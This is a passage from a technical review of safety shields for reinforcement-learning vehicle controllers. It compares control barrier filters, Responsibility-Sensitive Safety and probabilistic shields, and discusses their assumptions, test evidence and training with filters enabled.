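where $\ell$ is 4.6 metres, the length of a car. For a car 20 metres behind another, the share is $24.6/29.2$, or 84%. It may use 1.7 of the 2 metres, and the car in front may use 0.3. An even split would waste much of the allowance on a front car that is moving away.

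The shares always add up to one, but they protect the gap only if the cars also measure their losses in a compatible way. For example, two points might be predicted to be 4 metres apart, one directly north of the other. Each then moves 3 metres east of its predicted position and 1 metre towards the other point. Each is now 4.2 metres from where the other was predicted to be, so each appears to have increased the distance, but the points are only 2 metres apart.

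Xu and colleagues avoid this by fixing a direction in advance. Each car computes the braking predictions for both cars and the line along which the two predicted rectangles are separated. It then limits how far its nearest corner may move towards the other car along that line. In the two-point example, each point has moved 1 metre in this direction, and these movements add up to the true loss of 2 metres. The same calculation works for every predicted step, and the allowance is larger at steps where the braking cars would be farther apart.

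Each vehicle has to broadcast its state and route once per step, but the vehicles don't have to negotiate over their actions. The guarantee holds for any division into shares, and the division affects only how freely each car can move. However, the shield rejects some safe combinations, such as one car using more than its share while the other uses less. The method also works only if the other car observes its own limit, and a human driver has not agreed to do that.

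### Eleven filters and ten unsafe policies

Xu and colleagues deliberately tested the shield on ten policies from an early stage of training, when the vehicles drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each of the maps described earlier, the roundabout and the intersection, for a total of 60 runs per filter. The researchers tuned every filter and gave them all the same nominal actions and the same solver.

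| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Full-braking fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – | 4.7 to 15.8 ms |
| Backup CBF, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, half shares | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
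| Backup-Horizon CBF, one central computer | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, simplified vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.0 ms |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

The five one-step filters needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and all their collisions followed such steps. For four of the five, most collisions were contacts with a lane boundary rather than with another car. The weakest filter prevented only about one collision in eight and slowed the traffic.

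The longer prediction, not the more accurate geometry, prevented collisions. One of the five one-step filters used the same exact rectangular vehicle shapes and sharing rule as the Backup-Horizon CBF and differed only in how far ahead it predicted. It had 0.61 collisions per km. Another variant predicted motion to a standstill but used simpler rounded shapes, and it had no collisions.

The two variants that left the certified set both divided the allowed loss in half and measured it against the other vehicle's predicted position, as in the example with the two points. They avoided collisions in these runs, but the proof no longer applied once they had left the set. Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee throughout, but it fell back to full braking about once in 15 vehicle steps, compared with about once in 300 for the Backup-Horizon CBF.

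The certified filters increased throughput as well as safety. About 1.2 vehicles per second reached their exits, compared with 0.87 without a filter, because vehicles that would have collided completed their routes.

A central computer brought no benefit here. It used the fallback more often, because a failed check for two vehicles made both of them brake, whereas a decentralised shield can brake just its own vehicle. Its computing time also grew quickly with traffic and exceeded the 100 milliseconds available per step with 20 or more vehicles. The decentralised version took 8 milliseconds on average with 50 vehicles, assuming that each vehicle has its own processor.

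The absence of collisions would be weak evidence by itself. Sixty one-minute runs with 12 or 16 vehicles amount to 14 vehicle-hours, or at most 700 km at the speed limit of 50 km/h. A true rate of one collision in 250 km could still produce none over that distance. The proof is a stronger reason to expect no collisions under the simulator's assumptions, and the runs check that the software does what the proof requires. The runs are much better evidence against the one-step filters, which failed in ordinary-looking traffic as well as in a constructed example.

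### Judging the policy by its backup

A shield that always requires an escape manoeuvre can reject a safe action. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* on a simulated five-lane road. The controller drives straight ahead at 10 m/s in an empty lane. The escape manoeuvre, or backup, is a change to a lane farther over, with another vehicle in the lane between. The backup would soon conflict with that vehicle, so the shield starts it early, although the car could have safely continued straight.

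Kim and colleagues compare three methods by how often they leave the controller's action unchanged. The backup CBF did so 60.8% of the time and model predictive shielding 67.5%, while the third method, gatekeeper, never intervened. Model predictive shielding checks whether the car could follow its controller for one step and then switch to the backup. Gatekeeper checks many switching times, up to six seconds ahead in this test, and picks the latest one that works. One step is among the options, so gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts.

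This difference can determine whether the vehicle reaches its goal. In another test, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could avoid the obstacle only by hiding in a pocket in the wall. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and went on, whereas with the other two methods it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal.

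These results average only five trials per scenario, and the driving example depends on an awkward backup. A backup that braked in an empty lane would probably have passed the check at every step, so the shield might not have needed gatekeeper. Kim and colleagues list the quality of the backup among the limits of all three methods.

Gatekeeper also relies more on its predictions. If an immediate switch to the backup would fail but a switch in four seconds would work, the car has no checked escape until then and is safe only if the policy and the surrounding traffic behave as predicted. In these tests, the controllers were conventional and the obstacles' motion was known. A learned driving policy reacts to other road users, so the shield would have to simulate both the network and their responses. Model predictive shielding and the Backup-Horizon CBF need to predict the policy for only one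 step, which makes them more cautious but less exposed to prediction errors.

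## What does the promise leave out in real traffic?

Xu and colleagues' proof for the Backup-Horizon CBF rests on three stated assumptions. First, the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts at the instants when the shield checks them. Second, they start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and any vehicle that appears later leaves them in such a state. Third, all the vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes by radio without delay or loss. On a public road, the proof would also have to assume accurate perception, because a car there has to learn from its own sensors what the simulated cars receive by radio.

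### The car's own motion

Xu and colleagues use a kinematic bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without sliding. The model has no term for a wet road or a worn tyre.

Suppose the shield accepts a state in which a car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² would stop just short of a stationary vehicle 52 metres ahead. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 78 metres and hits the vehicle at 14 m/s (52 km/h). If the road is dry but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 5 metres at full speed and hits the vehicle at nearly 8 m/s (28 km/h). In both cases all the shield's earlier checks would have passed, and the error would show up only after the car had started braking.

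A shield can allow for both problems by assuming weak brakes and a delay. But unless the car can estimate its grip, the shield then requires 83 metres instead of 52, even on a dry road. The tests by Xu and colleagues can't reveal such errors, because their simulator moves the cars with the same equations the shield uses for its predictions.

The guarantee also holds only at the checks, which are a tenth of a second apart. Two cars crossing at right angles at 50 km/h each travel 1.39 metres between checks. Suppose that at one check the front of the first car is 10 centimetres short of the second car's side, and that at the next check the tail of the second car has cleared the first by 10 centimetres. Both checks pass, yet halfway between them the cars overlap by 60 centimetres. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the braking prediction makes it unlikely, because braking cars move less per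 step and an earlier prediction would probably have shown the overlap. With 100 checks per second, the cars would move only 14 centimetres between checks, and the required clearance of 10 centimetres would be enough in this example.

The assumption of a safe start fails when another car cuts in, or when a human driver switches the system on while following too closely. How often it fails depends partly on the shield's assumptions about other drivers. Wang and Althoff's motorway shield, which allows for a wide range of movements by neighbouring cars, found no safe plan at the start of 16.5% of its runs. In the roundabout test described below, where all the cars cooperate, all 1,264 recorded starting states were recoverable. The comparison is rough because the roads and speeds are very different.

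### Objects that the shield doesn't know about

The shield can allow for a known sensor error by adding it to the required gap. Speed errors can matter more than distance errors. If a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and the sensors report 21, its braking distance at 6 m/s² appears 3.4 metres longer than it is, so the shield accepts a gap 3.4 metres too short.

An undetected pedestrian is a different problem, because the shield has no constraint to tighten. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated cars, notes in its safety report that hazards can arise even when a system works as designed. It asks for a car that "rarely fails to detect a pedestrian in its path". That standard allows some missed detections, so a guarantee that depends on perception can't be absolute.

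*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes that at least two independent subsystems, using different kinds of sensor, should be able to detect any object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Confirming the 30,000-hour rate for each subsystem takes far less data than confirming the billion-hour rate for the pair. But the errors may not be independent, because heavy rain or an unusual object could confuse both subsystems at once. If one error in a thousand is shared, the combined rate rises to about one in 30 million hours.

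### What other drivers might do

No shield can protect a car against everything that other drivers could do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. Nothing it does can ensure that its neighbours won't hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. Every usable guarantee therefore has to exclude some behaviour by other drivers.

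Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye exclude unreasonable behaviour by other road users from their promise. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The goal is a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

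For two cars driving in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{acc}} t_r^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}} t_r)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} \right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $t_r$ is the rear car's response time. $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the minimum braking it will apply afterwards, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

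When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\text{acc}}$, and it must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, explains that the formula includes the response time because no car could follow the rule otherwise. The safety proof is an induction like the one for the Backup-Horizon CBF, with the proper response as the backup manoeuvre.

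The table shows how much room the rear car needs under each assumption about the car ahead. The rear car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². In the first three rows, it may accelerate at 3 m/s² for half a second before braking.

| Assumption about the car ahead | Gap if it travels at 20 m/s | Gap if it travels at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| It could stop on the spot | 71 m | 71 m |
| It brakes at 8 m/s² at most | 46 m | 32 m |
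| It brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 38 m | 19 m |
| It is connected, and both cars brake at 6 m/s² in the same step | 19 m | 0 m |

In the first row, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. In the last row, two cars at the same speed could in theory drive bumper to bumper, because they would stop in the same distance. But if the braking message arrived half a second late, the rear car would need a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid hitting the car ahead.

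The assumptions in the middle rows can also fail. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than it could by braking, so the car behind may hit it despite having kept the RSS distance. Because the choice of $b_f$ trades safety against traffic flow, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it, with different values for wet or icy roads.

RSS also avoids some of the conflicts that slack variables have to resolve, such as when a car is between two others. RSS makes only the rear car responsible for the gap, so the middle car has no constraint for the vehicle behind it. Each relevant neighbour then sets an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the rules could contradict each other if front cars also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind.

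However, this means that RSS guarantees only that the car in front would not be to blame for a rear-end collision after a hard stop, and the collision could still happen. The same applies to the earlier cut-in example. With the values from the table's second row, the RSS distance is 62 metres and the gap is only 30, so the driver cutting in would presumably be responsible. Guaranteeing that no collision will happen requires everyone to follow the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes the same point about RSS proofs, which place conditions on all traffic participants, not only on the automated car.

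IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model has to consider in a set of traffic scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how developers can choose and validate values for these assumptions. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception or prediction errors, and it states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Compliance therefore shows that a developer has considered certain behaviour by other road users, but a compliant car can still fail to detect them.

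### What a probability bound promises

A shield can assign rare behaviour a probability and limit the risk instead of excluding it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2022) does this for errors in the vehicle model, because ordinary barrier functions need a good model of the car.

Such a limit can look strict for one step and still allow a high risk of violation over a whole journey. Suppose a barrier condition holds with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent. At ten steps per second, the probability that it holds for a full ten seconds is only 37%. Keeping violations below one in a million hours would require a violation probability of less than 3 in 100 billion at each step. Not every violation leads to a collision, and real errors often last for many steps, so separate violations are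 rarer than this calculation suggests.

A manoeuvre with 50 steps, each 99.9% safe, is about 95% safe. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, therefore estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will be safe. Their shield learns these estimates from experience and makes risky manoeuvres less likely, but it sets no fixed limit on the risk. They tested it in a grid world with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors.

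Some shields from formal methods use a limit on risk over the whole run, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a common type, the "δ-shield", doesn't enforce it. A δ-shield blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available, so several moderately risky actions can each pass this test and together exceed the limit.

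Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the kind they study can enforce such a limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it. Suppose a trip leads to road A or road B with equal probability, each road offers one reckless action that always ends in a crash, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one road meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both always crashes. When the policy chooses the reckless action on road A, the shield has no information about what it would have done on road B. A shield that allows the action on both roads is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks it on either road interferes with a policy that met the limit.

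*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), avoids this dilemma by requiring the policy to specify, along with each action, how to divide its remaining risk budget among the situations that could follow. In the example, the policy would have to choose before the trip which road gets the budget. Within its model, the shield then accepts every safe policy and no unsafe one.

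The model's transition probabilities are estimated from samples, which give a range that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, say 99%. If the range does contain them, the promise holds, and the risk of breaking the safety rule stays below the limit even for the worst probabilities in the range. On the road, the probabilities of rare events would be the hardest to estimate. Estimating how often drivers brake without warning in front of an automated car takes a large number of encounters, and those drivers may change their behaviour as automated cars become more common.

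### A roundabout full of controlled cars

Xu and colleagues' closest test to real traffic uses drone recordings of the Aachen roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road, totaling 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. In simulation, they replaced every human-driven vehicle with a controlled one of the same size that appeared at the same time, with the same position and speed, and followed the same route. Ten trained policies drove these vehicles, with the Backup-Horizon CBF as the shield.

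| | Human drivers | Shielded policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No controlled vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, and the guarantee held at every step. Trips were 14% faster. However, neither the reward nor the shield penalised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and it was about four times as high.

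About 90% of the time saved came from the approach to the roundabout. When a circulating car was 3.9 seconds away, human drivers entered ahead of it about half the time. The policies were equally likely to enter when the car was only 1.4 seconds away. In one scene, a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s because another car had entered in front of it. The shield has no right-of-way rule, so it allows any entry after which all the vehicles could still stop safely. Under RSS, right of way is given, not taken, so some of these entries might count as faults.

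The 14% does not show what a shielded car would gain among human drivers, because every vehicle in the simulation was automated, knew the others' routes and kept to its share of the permitted loss of margin. A human driver might brake late when a car pulls out 1.4 seconds ahead, or not brake at all. The recordings can't show how people would react, because human drivers rarely entered such gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy can be wrong for another whose unusual actions confuse people. The selected periods also contained no pedestrians or cyclists, who don't broadcast their positions and can't take part in the scheme.

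### What zero collisions prove

If the probability of a collision is $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A test with no collisions therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, collision rates above about $3/n$ per episode.

| Test without a collision | Size | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
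|---|---|---|
| Hegde and Bouroche, motorway merge | 100 episodes | 3% per episode |
| Kochdumper and colleagues, recorded scenarios | 2,000 scenarios | 0.15% per scenario |
| Xu and colleagues, roundabout | 115 km | one collision per 38 km |

If each of the ten policies drove the whole 115 km, the last figure improves to one collision per 380 km at best, since the ten runs would share the same traffic.

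Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At that rate, human drivers would cover 115 km without a crash more than 99.9% of the time, so a clean record over this distance can't distinguish a very safe system from one that is thousands of times worse than people. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches the human rate would take about 2.5 million km without a collision. The two measures also differ, because Xu and colleagues count every contact, while police reports omit many minor ones.

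Fatal accidents are much rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph, and say that a test would have to be longer than that. A system as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatality, so the test needs about 90 million miles by the rule of three. Testing for their own target, a system a thousand times safer than people, would take 90 billion. They add that any change to the planning software would require a new test, and that miles driven on empty roads are little evidence of safety.

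They use these numbers to argue for proofs, and the argument is sound for planning errors. A proof covers every state that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. But it doesn't show that the assumptions hold on the road. Only data can show how often brakes underperform, sensors miss an object or drivers behave unreasonably, and the rule of three applies to those data too.

### Separate safety layers in commercial systems

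Some companies do check their learned planners with separate software. The robotaxi company Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end AI systems introduces risks, a view in which Waymo has a commercial interest.

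This layer occupies the same position as a safety shield, but it may work quite differently. Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, whereas the shields in the previous sections mostly use explicit formulas. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same underlying model generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same objects as the model. Neither post gives the constraints, the response to a rejected trajectory or the number of interventions.

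A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) shows a similar arrangement, with safety guardrails and two possible results, a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. That resembles replacement more than projection. On its blog, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. Neither description includes equations or a safety proof.

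Mobileye has published much more of the mathematics, since RSS is its own model. It says RSS is the part of its system that encodes safety principles "that don't need to be learned". Mobileye assesses perception separately from the driving policy and defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This fits the limits of RSS, which can correct a bad plan but can't make up for an object that perception missed. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that the certification company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4, meaning automated driving that doesn't rely on a human to take over.

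Waymo also has the road data that the academic tests lack. It reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and by December 2025 it was reporting a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Those figures reflect the complete system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. To measure what the validation layer contributes, Waymo would have to report how often the layer rejects a trajectory and how many rejected trajectories would have ended in a collision.

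## Should the policy be trained with the shield switched on?

Xu and colleagues finished training their roundabout policies with the shield running. Engineers can also add a shield after training, or train without one and build its constraint into the reward. The Backup-Horizon CBF's guarantee holds for any policy, so the choice mainly affects how often cars collide during training and how well they drive afterwards.

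### Adding the shield after training

Adding the shield after training is simplest, but the policy has then learned to control a vehicle that always carries out its actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. A policy trained without a filter scored 222 out of 250 when it flew unfiltered, and 200 when an MPC filter corrected it. A policy trained with the filter scored 214 with it, and its control inputs changed less than half as fast.

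A much simpler measure achieved most of that gain. A policy trained without a filter, but with a small penalty for each constraint violation, scored 210 when the filter was added afterwards. The scores varied by about 14 points, so the difference between 210 and 214 means little.

The loss can be much larger if the constraints are crude. Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested a driving policy that has an MPC planner as its output layer, switching on the planner's road and vehicle constraints only for the test. The sum of the collision and off-road rates rose from 0.045 to 0.307. For the best version trained with the constraints, the sum was 0.050.

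The shape of the constraints may explain part of the damage. The ellipse around a neighbouring car extends well past its sides, so two cars 2 metres wide must stay 83 centimetres apart when side by side. If a policy has learned to pass closer than that, the planner will push the car away from the path the policy chose.

### Which action should the algorithm store?

In the car-following example, the policy proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the shield applies −2 m/s² instead. The learning algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The reward and the next state result from braking, so it is not obvious whether to store the proposed action or the applied one.

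On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from the current policy's own actions. If the policy proposes +1 and the shield replaces it with −2, the algorithm must store +1, according to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, because the update makes the action the policy sampled more or less likely. The record is still correct if the shield counts as part of the environment, since proposing +1 in this state does lead to braking.

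Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can store either the policy's proposed action or the shield's corrected one. Many train two networks: a critic, which estimates the return of each action, and an actor, the policy, which shifts towards actions with higher estimates. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* describes a common mistake with this arrangement.

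If the critic trains on applied actions while the actor searches for the best proposal, the actor relies on estimates for actions the critic has never trained on. In the example, the critic would have data only for braking at 2 m/s² or harder, but the actor would use its estimate for accelerating at 1 m/s². *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the critic on proposed actions too.

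### Why the gradient goes flat

In the example, the shield changes every proposed acceleration between −2 and +3 m/s² to −2. These proposals cover more than half of the car's range of −6 to +3, and they all lead to the same reward and next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing. An accurate critic gives these proposals the same value, so the actor gets no signal that +1 is closer to a safe action than +3. If this happens across much of the action range early in training, learning can stall.

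Some designs make the shield the last layer of the policy network and compute gradients through it. The applied acceleration in the example is then

$$a = \min(a_{\text{nom}},\, -2),$$

and its derivative with respect to $a_{\text{nom}}$ is zero whenever the shield intervenes. If the policy also controls the steering, the gradient disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the constraint. The policy could still learn to steer better, but not to brake earlier.

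Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal value functions are the same whether the shield is part of the policy or the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the shield was in the policy, because a critic network smooths over some of the flat region when the shield is in the environment. With suitable remedies, putting the shield in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment across a range of tasks.

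Projection causes a different problem for Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated return. If that action is unsafe, the nearest safe one may be a poor choice. For example, if the policy picks a swerve around an obstacle and the shield allows only half of it, braking in a straight line might be better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) recommends searching for the best action within the safe set instead.

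### A penalty on interventions

The usual remedy for the flat gradient is to subtract a penalty that grows with the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha \,\lVert u_{\text{nom}} - u \rVert^2.$$

In the example, the penalty is $25\alpha$ for proposing +3, $9\alpha$ for +1 and zero for −2, which again gives the actor a gradient towards braking. A fixed penalty for every intervention would lower the whole flat region by the same amount, leaving it flat.

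In theory, any positive weight $\alpha$ on the correction penalty is enough to make unsafe proposals suboptimal, which is not true of the quadratic slack penalty in a softened shield. The policy could always propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise argue that an optimal policy would never trigger a correction. But real training stops short of the optimum, and their results depend heavily on the weight.

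### Does the shield hold back learning?

A shield also restricts what the policy can try. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this need not lower the performance the policy can eventually reach, provided the shield is permissive enough. If the shield blocks safe actions, the policy can never learn to use them.

Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found such a drawback with a simulated robot that had to reach goals among pillars and L-shaped walls. An MPC shield with hard distance constraints prevented every collision, but in the two harder environments the robot reached fewer goals with it than with any other method tested. They then moved the obstacle distances into the quantity that the MPC minimises and trained a second agent to adjust their weights. The robot reached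 more goals and almost never collided. This design gives up the hard constraint, so it can't rule out a collision. The original shield also planned only a limited distance ahead, and a less restrictive hard shield might have done better.

Filtering can speed up learning, because the policy spends less time in states it can't recover from. Drone policies trained with the filter reached 80% of their final score in about a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. Each step took around five times as long to compute, so computing time fell by only about half. Filtering also cut the share of training steps with a violation from 83% to 0.2%, and the remaining violations came from slack in the filter.

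*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster learning for a drifting car as well. The filter changed the policy's planned curvature heavily early in training and much less later.

### When the policy relies on the shield

If the shield always brakes for the policy during training and there is no penalty for interventions, the policy has no incentive to learn to brake. This does no harm while the shield works, but if the shield fails, or the car enters a state where the shield has no solution, the policy may be accelerating towards the car in front.

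In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) trained a lane-keeping policy in the racing simulator TORCS with a precomputed shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. The car stayed on the road, but its momentum often carried it very close to the right edge. Politowicz and colleagues believe the policy used the shield as a "crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions. They also blame the practice of crediting the reward to the proposed action rather than the applied one. With their own shield, which credits the applied action, the policy learned the task in 40 episodes.

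The evidence for this explanation is thin. The reward was zero anywhere on the road and −200 off it, so the policy received no penalty for driving near the edge. The two shields blocked different actions, and the policy with the precomputed shield could choose from only five steering commands. The comparison therefore can't show which action an algorithm should store. Politowicz and colleagues also didn't test the policy with its shield removed, which would have tested its reliance on the shield more directly.

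Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did run that test on their drone policies, with four different penalty weights.

| Penalty weight α | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a low penalty weight, the policy flew well with the filter but could barely fly without it. A weight of 10 prevented this loss of performance with almost no drawback. The filter was still needed, because the policies violated constraints without it, though less often at higher weights. Some violations were expected because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the position limits.

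### Fine-tuning on a new road

A policy that collides on an unfamiliar road needs more training there, but training on a real road can't include collisions. Xu and colleagues simulated this situation with the ten unsafe policies from their filter comparison. They fine-tuned each policy once on its original map and once on the other map, for 20 runs per method, each covering 5.7 hours of traffic. In the runs with a filter, the reward included a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the vehicle's next speed and steering angle.

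| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| One-step filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Backup CBF, fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered policies had 0.89 collisions per km. Training with the Backup-Horizon CBF cut this by 95%, mostly within the first 40 of 100 iterations. The number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the vehicles did not become safer by standing still.

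The 20 runs with this filter total about 1,600 vehicle-hours without a collision, over a hundred times as much driving as in the earlier filter comparison. Policies trained with model predictive shielding learned equally well, even though it replaces unsafe actions with full braking. The fixed-horizon filter also prevented collisions, but lost its guarantee in 19 of 20 runs.

Training with the filter also helps if the filter stays on afterwards, because it intervenes less often. The Backup-Horizon CBF changed 13.7% of the policies' actions before fine-tuning and 6.1% after. Its full-braking fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle steps.

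These results are good evidence that training with a filter and an intervention penalty doesn't have to make a policy dependent on the filter. They don't show how much the penalty contributed, because every filtered run used one. A rate of 0.04 collisions per km is still one every 25 km, far too many for a car without a shield. The policies were presumably tested on the roads where they had just trained, and earlier results from the same simulator suggest they would do worse on a third map.

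### Turning the constraint into a reward

A barrier condition can also guide training without a filter. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, insert the policy's action into the condition and calculate the amount $\psi$ by which it satisfies or misses the requirement. The safety reward is

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\, 0\right\},\, 1\right\},$$

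where $\psi_{\text{th}}$ is the violation at which the penalty reaches its maximum. In the car-following example, accelerating at 1 m/s² leaves a margin of 2.4 metres when the condition requires 2.7, so $\psi$ is −0.3. If $\psi_{\text{th}}$ is 0.6, the reward is −0.5. The policy gets this signal immediately, long before a crash, and the algorithm doesn't have to solve a quadratic program. But the car carries out the unsafe action, so collisions still happen during training.

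Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with two common alternatives at a simulated junction with miniature vehicles. One alternative penalises short distances and the other penalises short times to collision. Their score added a point for each vehicle that reached its exit and subtracted a point for each collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving.

| Safety reward | Average score over all settings | Best score | Filter activation for the best policy |
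|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how strongly a barrier filter would have corrected the policy, although no filter changed its actions. A well-tuned time-to-collision reward came close to the barrier reward in both respects. The barrier reward's main advantage was that it worked at every setting tested and had one safety parameter to tune instead of two. The size of that advantage depends on which settings the researchers tried.

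Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned policies without a filter, using the longer-horizon barrier reward that had worked best in their pre-training tests. These policies ended up about as safe as those trained with the Backup-Horizon CBF, but they had 0.96 collisions per km during fine-tuning. That collision rate is acceptable in a simulator, where the reward is an easy way to prepare a policy for training with a shield.

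### Building constraints into a finished policy

Hartmann and Naghizadeh add constraints after self-play training by replacing the policy's output layer with their MPC planner. The planner accounts for the road edges and the four nearest vehicles.

The new policy then learns to copy the original, a process called distillation. The original policy drives all the cars at first, and the new policy gradually takes over. The original continues to supply the action it would have chosen in each situation, so the new policy also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

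Hartmann and Naghizadeh did this for a small and a large network, with nine training runs for each version. The table gives the sum of the collision and off-road rates per vehicle. None of the networks were trained on the Waymo scenes.

| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
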